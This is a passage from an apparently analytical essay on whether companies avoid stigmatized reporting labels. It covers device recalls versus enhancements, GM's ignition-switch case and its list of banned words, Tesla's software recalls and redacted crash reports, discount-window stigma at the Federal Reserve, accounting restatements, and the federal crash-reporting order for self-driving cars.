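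In 1,000 samples that contain the substance, the recall cuts the number of missed cases from 100 to 50, and the enhancement cuts it from 50 to 20. Both changes help patients, but the first is a recall because the test had fallen short of the 95 percent detection rate the company promised. A company that had promised only 90 percent could make the same change and call it an enhancement, as long as it wasn't violating some other rule.

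A published figure makes this boundary fairly easy to check, but another pair of examples, about a surgical tool with a hard-to-use hand piece, has no such figure. Replacing the hand piece is a recall if the company's investigation shows that the difficulty contributes to serious injuries and that the hand piece doesn't perform as represented. The replacement is an enhancement if the company determines that the difficulty doesn't change the risk and finds no violation. Because the company investigates its own product, a shallow investigation could lead to the milder label.

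The FDA also describes "routine servicing", which resembles the "maintenance event" in the factory example. Replacing a battery at the end of its normal life counts as servicing, but making the same repair to many devices does not, so a company can't avoid the recall label by calling such repairs servicing.

The FDA wrote the guidance because companies had trouble deciding which changes were recalls. The agency said this confusion led to inconsistent reporting and to delays between finding a defect and telling the public. It also wanted to address companies' concerns about enhancing their devices, since a company might put off an improvement that could look like an admission of fault. *Industry Slams Device Recall Guidance, Highlighting Perceived Flaws* (Gaffney, 2013) describes the opposite worry, that companies could disguise a recall as a product improvement.

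Industry disliked the 2013 draft, mainly because it would have required companies to report enhancements intended to reduce a risk to health. Jeffrey Shapiro, a device lawyer, argued that the FDA had no legal authority to add this duty. The manufacturer Boston Scientific called the duty unnecessary and burdensome, and complained that the draft did not define "violation". It also objected that the FDA had linked enhancements so closely to recalls that enhancements took on a "negative connotation" too.

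That last objection is about the name, and Boston Scientific made it openly to its regulator. But the company raised it alongside several complaints about extra work and legal authority, so we can learn little from it about how much the name alone mattered.

The final guidance defined "violation" and dropped the draft's requirement to report enhancements, which made the choice of label more important. A company must report a recall within 10 working days if the violation may present a risk to health, but it doesn't have to file this report for an enhancement. Under the draft, a company would have gained less by relabeling a risky fault, because it would have had to report the change either way.

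### General Motors and the word "defect"

Carmakers have a similar duty. Under the federal Safety Act, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. People commonly call this filing a recall. The duty therefore depends on the manufacturer judging that a problem is both a "defect" and related to "safety".

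In 2002 General Motors (GM) began selling small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A bump from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and could stop the airbags from deploying. GM did not recall the cars until February 2014. By 2015 it had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from working, according to a statement of facts that GM admitted was true. Prosecutors attached the statement to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

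In January 2008 GM gave engineers who worked on car interiors a training session that included advice on writing. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a 2014 settlement with GM, includes the slides. One lists "judgment words" to avoid, among them "defect", "safety", "failure" and "dangerous", as well as "Hindenburg" and "rolling sarcophagus". Another gives replacements:

| Instead of | Engineers should write |
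|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Good, bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |

Some of the advice was sensible. The slides contrast "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" with a report that windshield wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes, which is more useful to an engineer. But the slides' unhelpful examples also include a driver's remark that a fault was dangerous and had "almost caused accident". A near accident is a fact that matters a great deal when deciding whether to issue a recall.

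Such a rule can keep facts from reaching the legal trigger. Suppose a test driver's engine dies on a highway and he narrowly misses a truck. Following the guidelines, he writes that the ignition switch "does not perform to design". The investigator who reads this sees a part below specification, perhaps one of many. At GM, investigators took suspected safety problems to a weekly meeting of three people. If those three saw a potential safety defect, a committee made a preliminary decision and three vice presidents made the final one.

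People at each stage depended heavily on what others had told them. If no one writes that the car has a safety defect, the matter may never reach the people who can order a recall, and the five-day period has no obvious starting point, though every sentence in the file may still be accurate. Leaving out those words doesn't remove the legal duty, because the period starts when the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect, as NHTSA (2021) put it in a later letter to Tesla. But the agency has to work out that date afterwards from documents whose writers avoided the relevant words.

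The 2008 training came too late to explain GM's earlier decisions about the switch, and there is no direct evidence that it influenced the people who later investigated the switch. GM's treatment of the word "stall" is better evidence. In February 2005, GM sent dealers a preliminary notice about the switch that mentioned a potential "stall", according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), an investigation that GM commissioned. GM left the word out of the formal service bulletin that December.

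GM later admitted that a senior manager had ordered references to stalling left out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, although he knew customers would naturally say their cars were stalling. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) quotes Valukas explaining that "stall" was a "hot" word at GM because it suggested that the company should recall the car instead of issuing a bulletin.

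As a result, a dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. It told dealers to give customers who complained a small key insert that made the switch harder to turn by accident. Only about 430 customers received one between 2005 and 2014, while GM eventually recalled about 2.2 million cars. The missing word was probably not the main reason so few customers received the insert, because GM never told dealers to offer it to every owner.

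### Misunderstanding and delay at GM

GM's engineers may also have sincerely misjudged the danger. Valukas told the Senate that the engineers knew the cars stalled but did not consider this a safety issue, and that those investigating in 2004 and 2005 did not realize the airbags would fail (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). They therefore debated whether a repair was worth the money, and rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. NHTSA agreed that stalling was not always a safety defect. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2015), NHTSA had also received data on the faulty switch as early as 2003, some of it inconsistently categorized.

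However, GM had treated similar faults as safety defects. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), an advocacy group, notes that after a long dispute with NHTSA, GM recalled some 2002 models in 2004 because they could stall. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for a power steering fault unrelated to the ignition switch, and accepted that loss of power steering was a safety defect in itself. The ignition switch could also disable the Cobalt's power steering. GM's ignorance about the airbags helps explain why it underestimated the danger, but that ignorance doesn't explain as well why GM saw no safety defect at all.

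In 2006, an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, so for years investigators couldn't tell why newer cars had fewer airbag failures.

By the spring of 2012, some GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags. The law gave GM five working days to report a safety defect, but GM took about 20 months. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, staff kept the investigation "offline", outside the regular recall process, until they could fully explain and handle the problem. They delayed the formal decision that would have started the deadline, much as a company can delay deciding that a cyberattack is material. The 2014 settlement prohibited GM from postponing such a decision while it looked for the exact cause or a remedy, and required it to disavow parts of the 2008 training.

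GM paid a civil penalty of $35 million, or about $16 per recalled car. This was the maximum for a related series of violations. Without that cap, the penalty of up to $7,000 per car could have exceeded $15 billion. The Safety Act had no criminal penalty for failing to report a defect, so prosecutors charged GM with concealing facts from NHTSA and with wire fraud. GM forfeited another $900 million in 2015 under an agreement to defer prosecution.

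Clarence Ditlow, who led the Center for Auto Safety, said in Insurance Journal's *GM Kept Ignition Switch Fix Secret from Owners* (2014) that carmakers often use service bulletins, "satisfaction campaigns" and regional recalls to avoid a full recall. Recall Masters, a company that sells recall services, estimated that 223 of the 670 campaigns in one annual review were voluntary notices. Many of these may have been labeled correctly. GM's slides describe a "customer satisfaction" letter to the owners of 992 vans whose identification numbers contained a wrong digit. The error could cause trouble with registration but was unlikely to hurt anyone.

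### Recalls that arrive over the air

Carmakers can now repair some faults by sending new software to the car, without a dealer visit. In late September 2021 Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, recognize the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark, but it did not file a recall. NHTSA was already investigating crashes involving Autopilot.

On October 12, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice when it uses an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. Morris (2021) reported in *Fortune* that, according to the agency, the defect should have triggered a recall. NHTSA was more cautious in the letter, where it stated the general rule, asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall, and requested Tesla's technical or legal reasons if it did not.

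In February 2023, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, objected to the word "recall", calling it outdated and wrong for an over-the-air software update. He has a reasonable case. The word suggests that the owner has to take the car back, when the repair may happen overnight in the owner's garage. Using the same word for a quick download and the replacement of a faulty steering column could also make owners take it less seriously. And a company that often updates its cars may look less safe than a competitor that leaves small faults alone.

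The legal duty to recall a car depends on the danger in it, which is the same however the company repairs it. A recall notice tells owners and the regulator that the danger existed, and the manufacturer must then report each quarter how many cars it has repaired. Without a notice, people who crashed before the update might never learn that the company had found a fault. GM's unannounced switch change shows that a silent repair can also mislead investigators. A software update could have the same effect if it changed how a car behaved and left no public record.

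Tesla could accept all of this and still argue that its update improved the cars rather than fixed a defect. NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation. The answers would help show whether the update made the cars safer, but they wouldn't settle whether the cars had been defective. Better brakes would prevent some crashes in almost any older car, even one without a defect. The FDA can compare a blood test's actual sensitivity with the promised figure, but there may be no comparable figure for how well a car should recognize flashing lights.

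NHTSA still counts over-the-air repairs of safety defects as recalls. AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026), a trade site's count based on the agency's data, lists 39 software recalls in the first three months of 2026. Manufacturers could fix 15 of them over the air, covering 5.8 million of the 7.1 million vehicles. As more recalls require nothing of the owner, the word may become less alarming, just like the label in the worked model when it covers milder events. Owners might then pay less attention to the recalls that do require them to act.

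NHTSA has shown little sign of giving up the label. In January 2025, its *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* proposed requiring manufacturers to notify owners electronically as well as by mail, and revising some of the required wording. Covington (2026), a law firm's review of federal vehicle rules in the first half of 2026, describes many efforts at deregulation but no change to what counts as a recall. In August 2026, NHTSA rejected Tesla's argument that overly bright headlights were an inconsequential defect, and Tesla had to recall 20,349 cars, according to Popa (2026).

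### Waiting for a competitor to go first

A carmaker that calls a repair a recall may still choose when to announce it. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, studied 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73 percent occurred in clusters. On average, a cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days, and included 7.6 recalls after the first.

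They identified the clusters with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes another more likely. In a common version, the expected number of recalls per day at time t is

μ + Σ α × e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the date of each earlier recall, α is the increase that a recall causes, and β sets how quickly the increase fades. If the background rate is 0.1 a day and a recall adds 0.1, the rate rises to 0.2 and then falls back toward 0.1 unless another recall raises it.

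About half of all recalls would have fallen on days covered by clusters even if companies had spread their recalls evenly, which makes the figure of 73 percent less striking. If each cluster contained 8.6 recalls, there were about 265 clusters, which lasted about 9,000 days in total, or roughly half of the 48 years.

Share prices give companies a clearer reason to wait. The first recall in a cluster brought a stock market penalty up to 67 percent larger than later ones did. The penalty for going first also grew with the time since the last cluster, and the advantage of following shrank as the cluster went on. A company with a recall to announce would therefore prefer to let a competitor go first and then follow quickly. Since all these announcements are called recalls, the difference must come from something other than the label, perhaps how closely investors are watching, as with data breaches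 announced on busy news days.

A reason to wait doesn't prove that companies waited. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021), the University of Notre Dame's account of the study, describes companies as timing their recalls "consciously or unconsciously". Shared suppliers could produce the same clusters without any waiting. When the supplier Takata made faulty airbags, for example, several carmakers had to recall vehicles. If a supplier tells five carmakers about a bad part in the same week, their recalls will cluster even if each company acts promptly.

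A shared supplier could explain part of the price difference too. Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues (2025) argue that when a carmaker announces a recall, investors react more harshly to suppliers that get more of their revenue from that carmaker. If investors also recognize which competitors use the same part, those competitors' shares may fall on the day of the first recall. Their own recalls will then surprise investors less and move their share prices less, even if each company loses as much overall.

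Recalls could also cluster because one recall makes others happen sooner. After one carmaker recalls a part, NHTSA might ask other carmakers about it, or a company might check its own cars after reading about a competitor's recall. GM's 2004 recall for stalling, which followed a long dispute with NHTSA, shows that the agency can influence whether and when a company acts.

These explanations make different predictions. A shared supplier should produce clusters of recalls involving the same part, and regulatory pressure should produce clusters that follow agency inquiries. If companies are waiting for others to announce recalls first, clusters should also include unrelated parts, and the companies that follow should have known about their defects for longer than usual. Testing this last prediction requires knowing when each company discovered its defect. Roddel reports that the FDA requires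 this date for drug and device recalls but NHTSA does not, and that Kaitlin Wowak, one of the researchers, recommends that NHTSA require it.

A required date would make waiting riskier, but the company would still decide what counted as discovering a defect. If GM had dated its discovery from the first document that used the word "defect", its writing guidelines could have made that date years too late.

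## Is the label to blame, or penalties, workload and honest confusion?

When a factory doesn't report a leak as a "release", the word may not be the reason. The manager may fear a fine or a lawsuit, want to avoid two days of paperwork, read the rule differently from the agency, or not know about the leak. Other industries likely have examples of each. Companies that hid cyberattacks had lawsuits to fear, and Boston Scientific complained to the FDA about extra work. About half of the Washington State workplaces that kept an injury log used the wrong definition of a recordable case, and Becton Dickinson said it had overlooked events in its own service records.

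A regulator needs to know which explanation is right, because waiving a fine, shortening a form, rewriting a definition or requiring a sensor won't help much if managers are avoiding the label itself.

### What a clean test needs

Suppose 200 factories each leak 140 kilograms of the same vapor. An agency picks half of them at random and requires them to report such leaks as "releases". The other half must report them as "category B emissions", with the same form, deadline, fines and public database. If 60 factories in the first group report and 80 in the second do, the name "releases" has reduced the number of reports by about 20. Paperwork, ignorance and fear of fines can't explain the gap, because they should be about equally common in both groups.

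The agency has to assign the names. If the factories could choose, those with trivial leaks might prefer the milder name, and any difference in the neighbors' reactions could come from the leaks rather than the names.

Even this test would combine two effects: people may dislike the word "release", or they may have learned from experience that bad polluters file releases. The worked model assumes the second effect, since its readers treat every labeled event as typical of its kind. "Category B emission" has no such history at first, but it would acquire one if serious leaks kept being reported under that name. A new name could therefore increase reporting for a year or two and then stop working.

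### Two ways to borrow from the Federal Reserve

The nearest thing to this test comes from banking. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, runs a "discount window" that lends to banks short of cash. A loan can act like a report if outsiders find out about it, because they may conclude that the bank is in trouble.

In August 2007, early in the financial crisis, the Fed halved the extra interest it charged at its discount window and told leading banks that it would see borrowing as a sign of strength. Four big banks borrowed $500 million each and announced that they didn't need the money (Hu and Zhang, 2025, *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies*). Thirty days later, discount window borrowing had fallen back to $207 million.

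That December the Fed opened the Term Auction Facility, where banks bid for loans every two weeks. The same banks could borrow there or at the discount window, against the same collateral, and the Fed kept borrowers' names secret at both. In *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (2011, revised 2015), Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues used this overlap to look for stigma.

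Their test relies on the argument that a bank that doesn't mind using the window has no reason to bid above the window's rate in an auction. Suppose the window charges 2.5 percent. All winners of an auction pay the lowest accepted bid, so a bank that bids 2.5 percent pays at most 2.5 percent if it wins, and can still borrow at the window for 2.5 percent if it loses. If it bids 3 percent instead, it may win when the lowest accepted bid is 2.8 percent, and then it pays 0.3 points more than it had to.

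Yet banks bid above the window's rate in 56 percent of the 1,540 cases in which a bank took part in an auction. The sample covered 185 banks and 21 auctions between December 2007 and September 2008. When banks bid above the window's rate, the average excess was 44 basis points, or 0.44 percentage points, which adds about $34,000 to the cost of a 28-day loan of $100 million. In the auction just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the average excess rose to 143 basis points, or about $111,000 on the same loan. When borrowing in two private lending markets was more expensive than the window, banks that borrowed there paid an average of 42 to 46 basis points more than the window's rate.

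The pattern also fits a fear of exposure. The Fed published the window's weekly lending for each of its 12 districts, so borrowers were easier to guess in districts with few banks. Banks in the New York district, which had the most banks, were about 20 percent less likely than others to bid above the window's rate, but the size of the premium did not differ significantly between New York and elsewhere.

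### Does the premium measure stigma?

Bidding errors are unlikely to explain the premium. Half of the banks that ever bid above the window's rate did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered. They also couldn't safely assume that the final price would be lower than their bids, because most auctions after mid-March 2008 settled above the window's rate.

The two loans differed mostly in ways that favored the window. A bank could get a window loan the same day and repay it early, while the auction paid out three days later and did not allow early repayment. So a bank that bid above the window's rate was offering to pay more for a slightly worse loan.

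The three-day wait is a bigger problem for interpreting the premium. In Hu and Zhang's model, the weakest banks can't wait and go straight to the window, while stronger banks try the auction, so outsiders have good reason to think worse of a bank that used the window. Hu and Zhang's data on actual borrowers fit the model. Banks that relied on the window had less capital and more short-term debt than those that relied on the auction.

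If Hu and Zhang are right, banks were paying to avoid being mistaken for weaker ones. The category is still to blame, because it would hurt even a sound bank. In their model, no bank would bid above the window's rate if outsiders could see that it had borrowed from the Fed but not from which source. But renaming the window would have helped only briefly, because the weakest banks would have kept using it. The 44 basis points are therefore decent evidence that banks avoid a stigmatized category, but poor evidence that they object to its name.

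Hu and Zhang's model also implies that the auction could have worsened the window's stigma by drawing away stronger banks. Armantier and colleagues compared the premiums in private markets before and after the auctions began and found no sign of this.

*Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) examines loans between banks from 2014 to 2024. Banks that borrowed at the discount window were less likely to fail than the average bank (0.4 percent compared with 0.7 percent). Among banks that paid more than the window's rate to borrow elsewhere, 2.4 percent failed. The stigma may therefore have lasted after borrowing at the window stopped being a sign of weakness. But failures were rare, and loans from the window may have kept some borrowers from failing.

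Scott (2026), in *Stigma and the Discount Window*, doubts that such price gaps prove stigma. Window loans require collateral and loans between banks don't, so a bank might pay extra to avoid pledging its assets. He also notes that in the year after the 2023 banking turmoil, small banks did 48.6 percent of their borrowing from other banks at rates above the window's, compared with 1.6 percent for all banks. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar had already considered the difference in collateral, and noted that banks mostly pledge assets with few other uses. They also found that during the turmoil, banks that paid the higher rates could have borrowed an average of 76 percent of the money at the window with collateral already pledged there. Their evidence weakens Scott's objection about collateral, but his point about small banks limits how widely the result applies.

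Scott also argues that stigma may disappear when a bank is desperate. Borrowing at the discount window rose from $4.6 billion to $152 billion in six days in March 2023. A bank about to fail has little reputation left to protect, though it might have avoided the crisis by borrowing a month earlier.

### When the category stays and its history changes

In 1932, American banks could borrow from the discount window or from the new Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, and both kept borrowers' names secret. That August, the Clerk of the House of Representatives began publishing partial lists of the Corporation's borrowers. The public could now identify some of them, though the lender's name had not changed. Depositors withdrew more from the banks on the lists than from those left off, according to *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017).

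In *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019) found that after the leak only weaker banks with less cash in reserve used the Corporation, while the window attracted stronger ones. Because stronger banks avoided the Corporation, borrowing from it became a more accurate sign of weakness. In *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*, Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017) report that banks already on a list, which had less to lose, were 52 percent more likely to borrow from the Corporation after the leak. The Corporation charged 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than the window and made longer loans, but this was also true before the leak.

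In *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?*, Armantier and Holt (2024) isolated the effect of history in a laboratory. Participants played banks or investors. A bank that needed cash could borrow it for 20 at a discount window or for 40 elsewhere. Investors sometimes detected window borrowers and could refuse to fund them. Over the first 15 rounds, the share of banks needing cash that chose the window fell from 55 to 22 percent.

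The experimenters then required randomly chosen banks, including healthy ones, to use the window, so that a window loan revealed less about the borrower. In the last three rounds, 44 percent of banks that needed cash chose the window voluntarily. In an earlier experiment with the same rules from the start, the share reached 75 to 80 percent. The difference probably came from the rounds before the requirement began.

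In another version, the window became free after round 15. A bank that an investor funded earned 50, and borrowing elsewhere cost 40, which left 10. Even if investors detected three-quarters of window borrowers and refused them all, a free loan left the bank with 12.50 on average:

(1 − 0.75) × 50 = 12.50

The window was now the better choice whatever other banks did, but only 63 percent used it in the last three rounds. The share was still rising, so it might have gone higher in a longer game.

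Some of this may be habit, because a player who has learned to avoid the window won't discover that it has become safe. In the journal version of the paper, Armantier and Holt blame this inertia and find that adding a new lending facility can help. The Fed had tried a partial fresh start in 2003, when it created "primary credit" for sound banks and stopped asking why they needed money. Borrowing stayed low, but the Fed had also raised the rate from below its target for market rates to above it, which gave banks a reason other than stigma to borrow elsewhere.

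### Quiet corrections in company accounts

Companies that find mistakes in their published accounts also choose between two labels. If the error was material to an earlier year, the company must reissue that year's accounts. If it wasn't, the company can make a "revision", correcting the old figures in its next report without a separate announcement on Form 8-K. Accountants call these "Big R" and "little r" restatements.

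Reissued accounts made up most restatements in 2005 but only 24.3 percent in 2020, according to Cooley PubCo's *Corp Fin Chief Accountant addresses restatements* (2022). Lindsay McCord, an SEC official, asked whether companies were being objective when they chose between reissuing accounts and revising them. Relabeling may explain part of this shift, but companies must also have been making fewer errors or admitting fewer, because total restatements fell 81 percent from their 2006 peak. For every 100 restatements in 2006, there were 19 in 2020, about 14 of them revisions. Relabeling alone would have increased the number of revisions, but that number fell too, unless revisions made up less than 14 percent of the 2006 total.

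Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, examined the errors themselves using SEC guidance and common materiality benchmarks. She found that 29 percent of revisions were suspect, meaning the company arguably should have reissued its accounts. This is better evidence of relabeling than the change in shares, although materiality is partly a matter of judgment and some of these companies may have had good reasons for not reissuing.

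Choosing a revision over a restatement is weak evidence of stigma, because the choice also has financial consequences. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather Than Restatements?* (2019) explains that after a restatement, a company's shares may fall and it may take back bonuses it paid to managers based on the wrong figures. A manager who could lose a bonus would have reason to prefer a revision even if the word "restatement" carried no stigma.

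### Who pays for an honest "material weakness"?

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law, requires listed companies to assess the controls that keep errors out of their accounts and to disclose any serious flaw as a "material weakness". Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later restated their accounts because of errors linked to such flaws. Only a minority had disclosed the flaw while the accounts were wrong, and that share fell over time. Companies that needed to raise outside money were less likely to disclose, as one would expect if they feared investors' reaction. But investors might react to the flaw itself rather than to the label.

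Some of the companies that didn't report weak controls may not have known they had them. Weak controls are easier to recognize after an error has come to light, and a company with bad controls may also be bad at assessing them.

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found no evidence that, after restating, these companies were more likely to face penalties if they had failed to report a weakness. Companies that had reported one were generally more likely to be penalized. The evidence for SEC sanctions was similar but weaker. According to Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015), a likely reason is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

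Kaplow and Shavell's scheme depends on lighter penalties for those who confess, but these companies seem to have faced heavier ones. A well-advised company might therefore avoid the label "material weakness" even if investors attached no shame to it. But companies that reported a weakness may have had worse ones than those that didn't, which could explain both the report and the later penalty. In an American Accounting Association news release, the researchers called for stricter enforcement but conceded that this is difficult because assessing controls involves judgment.

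### How well the other studies isolate the label

Researchers inferred stigma in the studies below, or readers might be tempted to. None of the studies measured the cost of a name.

| Study | What it shows | Does it isolate the label? | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lalani and colleagues, devices | Companies file some reports of patients' deaths under other categories | No | The device may not have contributed to the death |
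| Everhart and colleagues, devices | Many reports arrive late, but reports of deaths are late less often | No, and the pattern points away from stigma | Poor records at a few large companies |
| GAO, injuries | Clinicians face pressure to keep injuries off the log | Partly, because the pressure concerns the category | Bonuses and contracts that depend on the count |
| Wuellner and Bonauto, injuries | Workplaces that miss cases more often use injury data to judge staff | No | Shift work and confusion about the rule |
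| Amir and colleagues, breaches | Companies hide worse attacks than they disclose | No, because the "material" heading did not yet exist | Fear of lawsuits, and the harm from the facts |
| Foerderer and Schuetz, breaches | Companies announce slightly more breaches on busy news days | No | Ordinary corporate calendars |
| Debevoise's counts, breaches | Companies moved from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01 of Form 8-K | Partly, because both headings are on one public form | Companies followed the SEC staff's advice |
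| Mukherjee and colleagues, recalls | Car recalls come in clusters | No, because every event has the same name | Shared suppliers and pressure from regulators |

The GAO survey has the most direct evidence of motive, because clinicians described what people had asked them to do, though much of the motive was financial. The Form 8-K counts come closest to a clean test, because companies report to the same audience under two headings. However, the headings have different legal meanings, and companies chose between them after judging their own incidents.

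General Motors' list of words to avoid is better evidence about the effect of wording than any of these studies, but even there a word is hard to separate from its legal consequences. The manager who had "stall" removed was trying to avoid NHTSA's attention, and would presumably have removed "engine shutoff" if the agency had been looking for that term.

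## What have crash reports for self-driving cars shown?

Since 2021, the United States has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems. This requirement is the closest existing precedent for reporting incidents with advanced AI, because the companies put AI software on public roads, update it often, and hold most of the evidence about its failures. A crash also leaves evidence outside the company, such as a police report, so outsiders should be able to check it more easily than a failure that happens entirely in software.

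### What the federal order requires

NHTSA, which also oversees car recalls, served its Standing General Order on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order covers driver assistance, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to stay attentive, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, or if someone tried to turn the system on in that time. What the company must do then depends on the damage and the type of system:

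| Worst result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| A small dent, when another car hits the company's car | No report | No report |

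Companies originally had to report a crash within one day and send an update after ten days (Buchalter, a law firm, 2023). A 2023 amendment to NHTSA's order introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 version applied the five-day deadline to serious crashes too and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose worst result was a towed vehicle.

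The deadline runs from "notice", which the order defines broadly. A news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit can count as notice, even if the company hasn't verified it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order was still in force in late 2026 and runs until April 2028. NHTSA also uses the reports. According to Covington, it began investigating the self-driving company Avride in May 2026 after reviewing crash footage and the company's own filings.

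NHTSA says companies have sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, and the reverse. Because the mistakes went in both directions, confusion is a more likely cause than stigma. But under the 2025 version of NHTSA's reporting order, a company that calls its self-driving system "driver assistance" no longer has to report minor crashes or tow-aways.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

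According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a videoconference the morning after the crash without mentioning that the car had dragged a pedestrian. They tried to show a video, but because of technical difficulties the part with the dragging didn't play. The one-day report Cruise filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, although it had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the written account, even in the report it filed ten days after the crash.

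Cruise used the correct label and met the deadline, so the event would have been counted correctly as a crash. But Cruise made a false statement by omission, leaving out the part of the event that it could not blame on the human driver who hit the pedestrian first. An unclear definition can't excuse the omission, because regulators asked for "post-crash details" on the form. The word "crash" doesn't explain it either, since Cruise used that word.

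Cruise gave NHTSA the video, which suggests that it did not expect to hide the dragging from the agency for long. Still, the company admitted in November 2024 that it had provided a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and report yearly on a new safety compliance program, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million that September for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).

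California's response probably hurt Cruise much more. State regulators suspended its license to run driverless cars, and the company lost its leaders and about a quarter of its workforce, as Fortune (2024) reported. In January 2024, Cruise also faced a possible state fine of $1.5 million for the omission and had offered to pay $75,000. But the suspension followed both a gruesome injury and an incomplete account of it, so it doesn't show how much the omission alone hurt the company.

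### Tesla's redacted narratives

The federal order lets companies claim confidentiality for only three parts of a report: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA tells companies to mark only the specific words that need protection, and doesn't promise to accept the claim.

Tesla, which had already clashed with NHTSA over whether a software fix was a recall, withholds all three in nearly every report. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla had redacted 99.9 percent of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted essentially none. Tesla files about 85 percent of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 so far, though Lambert cautions that its customers probably also drive more miles with driver assistance than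 anyone else's. Because Tesla files so many of the reports, the public can't read what happened in most of the crashes on file. Electrek (2026), the trade site Lambert writes for, reported in February that Tesla had also redacted every description of the 14 or more incidents involving its robotaxis in Austin, Texas.

Outsiders can recover some of the missing information. Reports still show the city, month, vehicle and time, and Lambert compares these details with local news stories about crashes that journalists had covered as ordinary accidents. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more deadly crashes identified this way. The method works best for deaths, because newspapers are much less likely to cover injuries such as a broken arm.

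In November 2025, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep documents about its reporting process confidential. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) that competitors could use the material to improve their own software and investigations, that NHTSA had long treated such information as confidential, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to "smear Tesla's brand".

Tesla's argument about competitors is reasonable for documents that describe how it collects data. The argument is less convincing for a few sentences about a car hitting a parked truck, especially when Tesla's competitors publish their own crash descriptions. Tesla's worry about its brand is closer to label stigma, but it is about what people might do with the details rather than the name of a category.

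Tesla's redaction of nearly every crash narrative looks more like a blanket policy than an attempt to hide only its worst crashes. If it wanted only to hide those, it would do better to publish the narratives of harmless crashes, just as restaurants post good scores. As in the worked model, the redactions may also lead readers to treat a minor crash like a serious one.

NHTSA receives the full text of crash reports, including the passages that companies redact from the public versions, so it is partly responsible for the redactions. In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to ask NHTSA why it allowed Tesla to redact so much when the agency's chief counsel can reject confidentiality claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

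### Reports that arrived months late

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into more than 120 Tesla reports, many of which had arrived several months or more after the crash. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

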